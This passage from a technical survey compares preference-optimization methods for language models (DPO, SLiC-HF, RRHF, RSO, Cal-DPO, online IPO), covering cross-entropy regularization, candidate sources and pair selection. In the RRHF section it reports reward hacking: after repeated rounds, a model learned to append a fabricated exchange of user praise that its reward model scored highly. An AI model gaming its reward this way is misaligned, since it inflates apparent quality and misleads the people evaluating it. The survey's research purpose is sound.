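In their most worrying experiment, they tried to train chat models to refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request in a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as preferred, and a reward model broke ties. DPO training on these pairs lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and the smaller Gemma 2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on held-out requests.

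In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. The model was trained to prefer one refusal to another, much like "No" to "Never", and the probability that refusals lost went to compliant responses. Adding a cross-entropy term prevented the drop in refusal rates. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates more than adding the term did. Discarding only the pairs of two refusals would not have been enough, because training on only the pairs of two non-refusals also lowered refusal rates.

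A fall in the preferred response's likelihood is not always a problem. In the three-response example used to derive DPO's optimum, B is better than A, but B's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.29 because C is better still. The average log-ratio over responses sampled from the reference model is never positive, so many typical responses have to lose probability if the model changes. *AIPO* (2024) reports a variant of DPO whose results improved while the likelihoods of both the preferred and rejected responses fell. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success on general instructions that the fall is often harmless in that setting.

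### The term returns

CPO and ORPO, both from 2024, have no reference model and train on the preferred response with cross-entropy. CPO's loss differs from SLiC-HF's in two ways: it replaces the hinge loss with a logistic loss, and it uses the preferred response as the cross-entropy target.

The clearest evidence for adding the term to DPO comes from Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They had Llama 2 70B Chat write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems, and paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that did not. The loss was DPO's plus

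−α log π(y+|x) / |y+|

with α = 1, after trials of values from 0.25 to 2. The term is thus an average over the response's tokens. These are the accuracies on the test problems after one round of training:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| DPO, after fine-tuning on the correct solutions | 60.3% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| Cross-entropy on human-written solutions | 63.5% |
| Cross-entropy on the model's correct solutions | 65.2% |
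| DPO with cross-entropy | 73.1% |

Combining the two losses worked much better than using either alone. DPO alone made correct solutions less probable. Cross-entropy alone made them more probable, but it raised the probability of incorrect solutions almost as fast, presumably because correct and incorrect solutions share most of their text. Training with both losses made correct solutions more probable and incorrect ones less so.

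The second row shows that fine-tuning on good responses before DPO, as is usual, did not make up for leaving out the cross-entropy term during DPO training. Pang and colleagues repeated the procedure with fresh solutions from each new model, and accuracy reached 81.6% after four rounds.

The combination spread quickly. *AIPO* adds the term to dampen rapid changes in the model's outputs, and cites Pang and colleagues and Meta's report on Llama 3 as precedents. By 2026 the combination was a standard option in TRL, a widely used training library. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a TRL setting that adds the two losses with equal weights.

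### Protection against over-optimization

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) derives the term from a cautious version of the RLHF objective. Many reward functions can fit a limited set of comparisons but disagree about responses outside the data. The paper therefore looks for the model that does best under the least favourable reward function, with a penalty on reward functions that fit the comparisons badly.

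The derivation measures a model's reward against that of some baseline responses, for example the preferred ones in the data:

1. For a given reward function, the highest possible average reward after the KL penalty is β log Z(x), which follows from the derivation of DPO.
2. The reward of a baseline response is β times its log-ratio under the best model, plus the same β log Z(x).
3. Subtracting the second from the first leaves −β times the log-ratio of the baseline response.

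The least favourable reward function makes this difference as small as possible, which means making the baseline responses as probable as possible, as cross-entropy training does. The penalty for fitting the comparisons badly becomes the DPO loss, so the full objective is DPO plus a cross-entropy term. Liu, Lu and colleagues call it Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). They prove that the trained model's shortfall against any other model shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, provided the data cover the responses that the other model would write.

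Their illustration has three responses and a single comparison, in which a beat b:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| A possible DPO solution | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| RPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As in the example by Azar and colleagues, DPO's loss does not fix the probability of a response outside the data, so the worst response, c, can get half of the probability. Adding a cross-entropy term on the good response, a, moves all of the probability to a.

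The example favours the term because the preferred response is also the best one available. If the single comparison had been b over c, the same reasoning would give b all the probability and leave none for a, so the term protects against unknown responses even when they are good. Putting all the probability on one response after a single comparison is also the overconfidence that Azar and colleagues criticized in DPO.

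### Cal-DPO fixes the reward scale instead

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, keep DPO's comparison but also give each response's log-ratio a fixed target. Their loss is

−log σ(r+ − r−) + (r+ − 1/(2β))² + (r− + 1/(2β))²

where r+ and r− are the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. The targets come from assigning rewards of ½ and −½ and dividing by β. If both log-ratios fall together, the first term is unchanged but the second grows. "Calibrated" here has a third meaning, namely that the implicit rewards match the true rewards in size as well as in order.

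A reward's absolute size cannot be inferred from comparisons, so the targets are an assumption. The targets also cannot hold for every response. At β = 0.1, a preferred response should become e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as it was under the reference model. If half of what the reference model writes counted as preferred, those responses would need a total probability of 74, when the maximum is 1. A model can approach the targets only on the small set of responses in its training data.

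On UltraFeedback, the preferred responses' log-ratios fell below zero under DPO but kept rising under Cal-DPO. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 28.13% to 21.76% with DPO and rose to 34.87% with Cal-DPO. But a hinge loss on the log-ratio gap, which like DPO's loss allows both likelihoods to fall, reached 33.74%, so a loss that depends only on the gap does not necessarily reduce mathematics accuracy. Perhaps the hinge loss helps because its gradient is zero once a pair reaches the margin, though Xiao, Yuan and colleagues did not test this.

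They also compared the methods on Reddit summaries and on dialogue, with GPT-4 as the judge. Each figure averages the win rates against the fine-tuned model's outputs and the preferred responses in the data:

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 64.40 | 64.34 |
| DPO with cross-entropy | 62.31 | 60.31 |
| CPO | 66.01 | 67.86 |
| Cal-DPO | 67.49 | 69.07 |

In these experiments, adding the cross-entropy term made DPO worse by two points on summaries and four on dialogue. It helped slightly on film reviews, raising the classifier-supplied reward from 0.617 to 0.627.

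### When the term helps and when it hurts

The quality of the responses being imitated may explain why these results differ from those of Pang and colleagues. A mathematics solution with the right answer is usually worth imitating, but a preferred summary or chat reply is only the better of two, and the model may already write better ones. In SLiC-HF, fine-tuning on people's preferred summaries helped far less than fine-tuning on the best of the model's own, which fits this explanation. But no experiment here varied the quality of the preferred responses while holding the rest of the method fixed, so the explanation remains an inference.

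The weight of the cross-entropy term also matters. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that DPO's gradient shrinks as the model learns a pair, while this weight stays fixed, so the cross-entropy term increasingly dominates and can cause overfitting. In its analysis, training behaved well with a weight of 1, but a weight of 10 produced extreme losses.

A worked example shows how the balance shifts. Take β = 0.1, a preferred response of 200 tokens, and a cross-entropy term with weight 1, averaged over tokens as in the loss of Pang and colleagues. The last two columns give the pull of each loss on the response's log-likelihood:

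| Lead in implicit reward | DPO | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Averaged over tokens, the cross-entropy term starts with a tenth of DPO's gradient multiplier and ends with a much larger one than DPO's. If it were summed over tokens instead, its multiplier would be 1, already twenty times DPO's at the first step. As with BRIO's ranking weight, a published loss weight is hard to interpret without knowing how each loss is normalized. In SLiC-HF the shift is abrupt, because only the cross-entropy term continues once a pair reaches the margin.

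The cross-entropy term is also not essential for methods without a reference model. SimPO uses neither, and it scored well above RRHF and SLiC-HF in the benchmark by Meng and colleagues, although those baselines had other disadvantages. The term is still used for reasoning tasks. *TELLER* (2026), a method for matching table entries to a knowledge base, applies it to the model's chosen written reasoning and combines it with a reference model and length normalization. *TELLER* treats falling likelihood and length bias as problems that need separate remedies.

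### Who gets the credit

Up to 2023, the papers record where the cross-entropy term came from. BRIO credits Edunov and colleagues, SLiC credits BRIO, and SLiC-HF refers back to SLiC's experiments with regularization.

Later papers usually trace the cross-entropy term to 2024. Pang and colleagues mention related observations by Pal and colleagues and in the CPO and ORPO papers. Liu, Lu and colleagues credit Pal and colleagues and the ORPO paper with similar components, and cite SLiC-HF only as a way to avoid training a reward model. *Rethinking DPO* credits Pang and colleagues with introducing the combination of this term with DPO, which is accurate but leaves out earlier ranking losses that used the term.

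The *Cal-DPO* paper writes SLiC's loss without its cross-entropy term and lists SLiC among the methods that ignore the absolute size of the rewards. That classification is correct for the hinge loss alone, but not for the full loss in the SLiC-HF paper.

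## Where the candidates come from and how good they are

A ranking loss gives a model information only about the outputs it compares. BRIO and SLiC took those outputs from the model they were training. The preference methods of 2023 could also take them from published datasets, in which people had already compared responses from other models. Using these datasets saved a lot of work but often gave worse results.

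| Method | Who writes the candidates | Number per input |
|---|---|---|
| BRIO | The model, by diverse beam search | 16 |
| SLiC | The model, usually by beam search | 15 |
| RRHF, dialogue | The model, plus two replies from the dataset | 6 |
| SLiC-HF, main version | The model, by sampling | 8 |
| SLiC-HF, direct version | Other models | 2 |
| DPO, film reviews | The model | 4 |
| DPO, summaries and dialogue | Other models | 2 |
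| RSO | The model, by sampling and then selection | 8 out of 64 |
| Online DPO and IPO | The model, throughout training | 2 |

Except in the last row, "the model" means the version before ranking training. Its candidates are on-policy at the first step and become off-policy as training changes the model.

### Candidate generation in BRIO and SLiC

Some earlier methods made bad examples by corrupting the target text according to fixed rules. Liu and colleagues instead had a summarizer write BRIO's candidates, which keeps the ranking task close to what the model does in use. They then had the trained model write new candidates for each article and continued training on those. This raised ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail from 47.78 to 48.01.

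The gain is small, given that the first-round model had already reached 48.07 with a beam of 20. The reported significance test compares the second round with BART, not with the first round. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier example of alternating between generation and training, the 2003 paper that introduced MERT. Because the second round reached its best score very quickly, they suggested generating candidates from the current model throughout training, but left this to future work.

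Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of generating SLiC's candidates. Beam search improved the combined ROUGE measure by 3.70% over the fine-tuned model, nucleus sampling by 3.51% and diverse beam search by 3.26%, though nucleus sampling did slightly better than the others on the Reddit stories. Earlier systems that generated candidates with one model and chose among them with another had worked better with diverse candidates. A plausible reason for the difference is that such a system needs only one good candidate, while calibration has to correct the outputs the model is likely to produce.

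The starting checkpoint mattered more than the decoding method. When Zhao and colleagues chose the fine-tuned checkpoint by how well it predicted held-out target texts rather than by its ROUGE score, the improvement rose from 3.96% to 4.93%. The checkpoint determines both the candidates and the starting weights for calibration, so this comparison can't show which of them caused the larger improvement.

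### Which candidates to keep

Memory often limits how many candidates a model can train on at once. *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?* (Adams, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) studies which ones to keep when summarizing hospital records (about 8,200 tokens on average), chemistry papers (5,400) and biomedical papers (3,100). With inputs this long, only four candidates per document fit on the GPU.

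For each document, two summarizers named PRIMERA and LongT5 wrote ten candidates each. Adams and colleagues then trained PRIMERA with BRIO's loss and a cross-entropy term on four of the 20, and between experiments they changed only the rule for picking the four. A combination of ROUGE and BERTScore supplied the order. The results are improvements over the fine-tuned model, in standard deviations of that combined score:

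| The four candidates | Hospital | Chemistry | Biomedical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 0.287 | 0.066 | 0.030 | 0.128 |
| From both extremes of quality | 0.263 | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.117 |
| Largest gaps in quality | 0.235 | 0.062 | 0.032 | 0.110 |
| Random | 0.220 | 0.081 | 0.028 | 0.110 |
| Worst | 0.193 | 0.069 | 0.039 | 0.100 |
| Best | 0.218 | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.098 |
| Smallest gaps in quality | 0.158 | 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.067 |
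| Least probable | 0.101 | 0.059 | 0.025 | 0.062 |
| Middling quality | 0.028 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.024 |

Training on the four worst candidates worked as well as training on the four best. Across all the experiments, the average quality of a set did not correlate consistently with the result (0.12, −0.10 and −0.51 on the three datasets). The average gap in quality within a set correlated positively on all three (0.48, 0.29 and 0.38). Adams and colleagues conclude that the gap matters more than the average quality.

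On average, random selection did as well as picking candidates with the largest gaps in quality, so the practical lesson is mostly to avoid candidates of nearly equal quality. Picking the most probable candidates came out ahead almost entirely because of the results on hospital records. On the chemistry papers, random selection beat every other rule.

On the hospital records, training also worked better when the model's ranking of the four candidates was already close to the metric's (a correlation of 0.52). Adams and colleagues suggest that large corrections to sequence likelihood may damage the model's ability to write.

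They found the opposite when they trained for faithfulness to the source. The good examples were the target text and GPT-3 paraphrases of it, and the bad ones were targets corrupted with swapped names and numbers or invented phrases. The loss pulled the model's internal representations of the good examples together and pushed those of the bad ones away, instead of acting on sequence likelihood. Training improved faithfulness by 0.179 when the model assigned high probability to the bad examples and low probability to the good ones, and by only 0.083 in the reverse case. The loss and the quality being trained both differed from those in the other experiments, so either could explain the reversal.

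Chemists then checked abstracts from three of the models for 25 papers. The fine-tuned model made 3.24 errors per abstract, the model trained for relevance 3.10 and the model trained for faithfulness 1.90, but the chemists ranked the faithfulness model as the least relevant. Choosing sets in which faithfulness and relevance ranked the candidates similarly improved faithfulness by an average of 0.151 and relevance by 0.049. The 14 selection rules that Adams and colleagues had compared for relevance, nine of which are in the table, averaged improvements of 0.022 in faithfulness and 0.094 in relevance.

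Adams and colleagues claim only trends, not causes, because the properties of a candidate set are correlated. For example, the most probable candidates also tend to be more relevant.

### SLiC-HF on other models' summaries and on its own

Zhao and colleagues compared SLiC-HF's direct version, trained on people's comparisons of other models' summaries, with the main version, for which the summarizer wrote eight candidates per post by drawing each token from the 40 most probable. With cross-entropy training on the target texts in each case, the results were:

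| Training pairs | Preferred to the target text | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| Other models' summaries, human labels | 82.92% | 41.0 |
| Own summaries, ordered by the reward model | 82.42% | 38.4 |
| Own summaries, ordered by the ranking model | 86.21% | 38.0 |

By this measure, the summarizer's own candidates helped only when the ranking model ordered them, and the ranking model also scored the results. The behaviour during training is better evidence. With other models' summaries, the loss fell as expected, but the outputs kept getting longer without levelling off. The 82.92% comes from a checkpoint that Zhao and colleagues picked with the ranking model, when the outputs had grown only moderately longer. With the summarizer's own candidates, training converged reliably. Zhao and colleagues suspect that training on text unlike the model's own harms the direct version, but they still recommend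 it for quick experiments because it is almost as simple as fine-tuning.

Increasing the number of candidates per post from eight to 64 raised the win rate only from 86.21% to 86.41% and made the summaries about two and a half words longer. Replacing the summarizer with an 11-billion-parameter model raised the win rate to 96.10%.

### RRHF and the best response in the set

Yuan and colleagues varied RRHF's candidates more widely than anyone else in 2023. They found that the trained model's average reward ended up close to the average reward of the best candidate in each training set, and therefore called RRHF a best-of-n learner. (Their formula for this puts the maximum and the average in the wrong order, so that it describes the best single source of responses instead.) The models' own candidates in this table come from diverse beam search:

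| Starting model | Candidates | Best candidate | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Dataset pair | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| LLaMA | Dataset pair and four of its own | −1.27 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca | Dataset pair | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Alpaca | Four of its own | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| Alpaca | Dataset pair and four of its own | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| Alpaca | The same, second round | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| Alpaca | The same, third round | −0.65 | −0.94 |

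LLaMA and Alpaca started with rewards of −1.89 and −1.18 and reached the same reward after training on the dataset pairs alone. LLaMA improved a lot, but Alpaca, which could already write better replies than the ones it was learning from, got worse.

On-policy candidates did not always help. LLaMA had not been trained to follow instructions, so its own replies were poor and rarely beat the better reply in the dataset. Adding them barely changed the best candidate's reward and did not improve the trained model's reward. Adding Alpaca's own replies raised both rewards.

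Repeated rounds improved Alpaca further, but its score fell further behind the best candidate's, with the gap between the last two columns growing from 0.07 after the first round to 0.29 after the third. In later rounds the model learned to add an imaginary exchange in which the user praises its reply, which the reward model scored highly. Yuan and colleagues removed such text from the test outputs but not from the training candidates, which explains part of the wider gap. Some of the improvement was real, since in 100 human comparisons the second-round model won ten against the first-round model, lost none and tied the rest. The last gain, from −0.96 to −0.94, is within the variation between repeated runs.

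### DPO's recipe and DPO's experiments

DPO's standard recipe starts on-policy because it samples both responses from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues note that in practice one would like to reuse public preference data, and they did so in two of their three experiments.

Only the film-review experiment used newly generated pairs. For Reddit summaries, people had compared outputs from a different model with similar training. For dialogue, an unknown large model had written both replies, so the reference model was a 2.8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the preferred replies.

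The pairs are still off-policy after that fine-tuning. They reflect another model's strengths and mistakes, and the trained model may make mistakes that no pair contains.

PPO avoids part of this problem because it can train on prompts that have no human comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues mention this difference and ask whether a DPO model could make similar use of new prompts by labeling its own responses to them.

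### Rejection sampling in RSO

RSO tries to train on pairs that π\*, the optimum in DPO's derivation, might have written. Nobody can sample from π\* directly, so Liu, Zhao and colleagues approximate it by filtering samples from the fine-tuned model:

1. Train a ranking model on the human comparisons.
2. Sample 64 responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model.
3. Estimate the probability p that each response beats a baseline response, and use log(p/(1 − p)) as its reward r. Under Bradley-Terry, this is the reward difference between the two.
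4. Accept each response with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward among the responses not yet accepted. Repeat with the rejected ones until eight have passed.
5. Form four pairs from the eight, let the ranking model choose the better response in each, and train with DPO's loss or a hinge loss.

The acceptance rule follows from the formula for π\*. The ratio of π\* to π_ref for a response is exp(r/β)/Z(x). Rejection sampling divides this ratio by its largest value, so Z(x) cancels, as it does in DPO.

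Suppose three responses beat the baseline with probabilities of 88%, 73% and 50%, which gives rewards of about 2, 1 and 0. With β = 0.5, the acceptance probabilities are 1, 0.14 and 0.02. A very large β accepts everything, so the pairs are ordinary samples from the fine-tuned model. A β near zero keeps only the highest-scoring responses, so the selection depends entirely on the reward model. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried β values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and 0.5 worked best.

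The method can only select from responses the fine-tuned model generates. A response with a probability of one in a thousand has about a 6% chance of appearing among 64 samples, however good it is.

The next table compares three sources of pairs for a 770-million-parameter model trained with DPO's loss. PaLM 2-L judged each output against the target text. Human raters saw one output from each of the three versions and chose the best, with some ties.

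| Training pairs | Reddit: judge | Reddit: people | Dialogue: judge | Dialogue: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons of other models | 67.72% | 21% | 24.01% | 15% |
| Own samples | 69.02% | 10% | 39.56% | 22% |
| Own samples after rejection | 71.86% | 48% | 40.98% | 31% |

Using the model's own samples did not reliably improve results by itself. On dialogue, it accounted for most of the gain in the judge's scores, and the rejection step added little. Even ordinary fine-tuning on the model's single best sample reached 24.99%, slightly more than DPO on the human comparisons. On Reddit, the rejection step contributed more. Human raters also chose the version trained on the model's own unfiltered samples less often than the one trained on other models' summaries, and gave it a lower average rating, 3.74 out of 5 against 3.84.

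The first row also differs from the others in its labels, which come from people instead of a model, and in its prompts, which come from the comparison dataset instead of the larger fine-tuning dataset. The extra prompts in the other rows could explain some of the gain that the paper attributes to better sampling.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues also tested using all 64 samples. With SLiC-HF's knockout tournament, which yields 63 pairs per prompt, this method scored 71.08%, nearly as much as RSO with four pairs. Without the tournament, it scored 68.84%. Winners advance in a tournament, so later pairs contain better responses, which has an effect similar to rejection sampling. Small differences here mean little, because the paper reports the score for unfiltered samples as 69.02% in one table and 68.51% in another.

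For an 11-billion-parameter model, the source of the pairs hardly mattered on Reddit, where all three versions scored between 85% and 86.1%. It still mattered on dialogue, where the scores were 52.80% for the human comparisons, 66.79% for own samples and 70.26% for RSO.

### New candidates during training

RSO still generates its candidates once. The online methods of 2024 sample new pairs from the current model at every step, which the BRIO paper had left to future work. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied this to DPO, IPO and SLiC, with a large language model choosing the better of the two responses each time. Human raters preferred the results to both the offline versions and RLHF.

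Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, compared the online losses with each other. Their "SLiC" is the hinge loss on log-ratios, although two of the six authors of SLiC-HF worked on the paper. At each step, the current model writes two summaries, y and y′, and a preference model estimates the probability p that y is better. The loss is then

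p · L(y, y′) + (1 − p) · L(y′, y)

where L is the chosen loss with its first response treated as preferred. This restores information that a single human label lacks. A pair with p = 0.55 and one with p = 0.95 now have different effects, so losses that can represent the strength of a preference have something to learn from.

The models had 770 million parameters and summarized news articles, and PaLM 2 judged the summaries. Online IPO won 60.8% of comparisons against online DPO and the same share against the online hinge loss, and those two methods performed equally well. All three also beat a reinforcement learning baseline, with IPO winning 79.1% of comparisons. The comparison with the baseline is weak because Calandriello and colleagues used the baseline as it stood after 10,000 steps, trained the other methods for up to 30,000, and picked the checkpoints that did best against it.

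Their theory explains how online sampling changes IPO's aim. Offline IPO looks for a model whose responses people prefer to those in the dataset. In the online version, the current model supplies the opposing responses too, so training is a contest of the model with itself. It settles at

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(P(y beats π)/β)

where P(y beats π) is the probability that people prefer y to a response drawn from π. This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither of two competing models could do better by changing alone, when each also pays a KL penalty.

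In theory, there is no such change for DPO. If preferences follow Bradley-Terry, the RLHF optimum is a stationary point of both online and offline DPO. Any practical advantage of online DPO must therefore come from conditions not covered by the derivation, such as limited data and imperfect optimization.

Calandriello and colleagues also tried drawing the pairs from a mixture of the current model and the reference model. The mixture averages the two models' scores at each token, with a weight of 0.125 or 0.25 on the reference model. This did about as well as plain online IPO. Plain online IPO won 51.5% of the comparisons, but the difference was within the variation between runs.

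Iterative DPO lies between the offline and online versions. The model generates a large batch of candidates, trains on them, and then generates the next batch. BRIO's second round did the same with a different loss and different labels. Pang and colleagues ran four rounds of iterative DPO, and accuracy on school mathematics rose from 73.1% after the first to 81.6% after the last. They labeled each solution by whether it reached the known correct answer. That label is harder to exploit than the reward model in RRHF's later rounds, which may be why repeated rounds kept improving accuracy.

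### Later studies of preference data

Researchers have since disagreed about what makes a pair useful for DPO. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the preferred response matters most and that the rejected response has a limited effect. On this account, a wide quality gap between the two responses helps mainly because the preferred response tends to be better, and online DPO is in effect fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

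In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng, Ivison and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of responses, with the preferred one written by a 3-billion-parameter model and the rejected one by a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The trained model matched Tulu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks, although Tulu 3's preference data had relied on much stronger models, including GPT-4o. They argue that the difference in quality within a pair is enough to teach a model, even when both responses are so weak that ordinary fine-tuning on them would make the model worse.

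DPO's loss compares the two responses, so whatever they have in common largely cancels. The model therefore learns mainly from how the stronger writer's response differs from the weaker writer's, and a model that is already better than both can still move in that direction. By the same reasoning, the model also learns any accidental difference, such as length.

Open models have adopted the idea in a modified form. The preference data for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3, both released in 2025, pair preferred responses from Qwen3 32B with rejected responses from Qwen3 0.6B. The quality gap is very wide, but the preferred responses are also good, and they come from a model far larger than the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 or the smaller of the Olmo 3 models. The success of these recipes could therefore be due to the gap, the quality of the preferred responses, or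 both.

A wider reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses is not always better. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) examined the common practice of pairing a model's highest-reward response with its lowest-reward one. Performance with this pairing declined as the number of samples grew. Choosing a rejected response about two standard deviations below the average reward worked better than choosing the lowest-reward one.

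The evidence for on-policy sampling is mixed too. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) found it three times as effective as a fixed dataset for a Llama 3 model but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. The paper proposes that a model first needs diverse data to learn the preferences, and only later benefits from high-quality data. RRHF's results with LLaMA and Alpaca show a similar contrast, with the simpler explanation that a model's own responses are useful candidates once some of them are good.

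Adams and colleagues' 2023 results fit the delta learning hypothesis best. The quality gap within a candidate set predicted success better than the set's average quality did, and the worst candidates were as useful for training as the best. The results also give some support to on-policy sampling, because probable candidates had an advantage on the hospital records and the least probable ones did poorly. None of this fits easily with the claim that the preferred response's quality matters most.

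Differences between the losses may explain part of the disagreement. Adams and colleagues kept a cross-entropy term on the human-written target, so they needed the candidates only for contrast. RRHF applies its cross-entropy term to the best candidate, so that candidate's quality matters directly, and Alpaca did get worse when the dataset's replies were weaker than its own. Geng and colleagues used a loss with no such term, so weak preferred responses did not lower the model's quality to match theirs. If this is right, weak pairs are harmful only when the loss also trains the model to imitate the preferred response. None of these studies tested this by varying the cross-entropy term and the quality of the pairs together.
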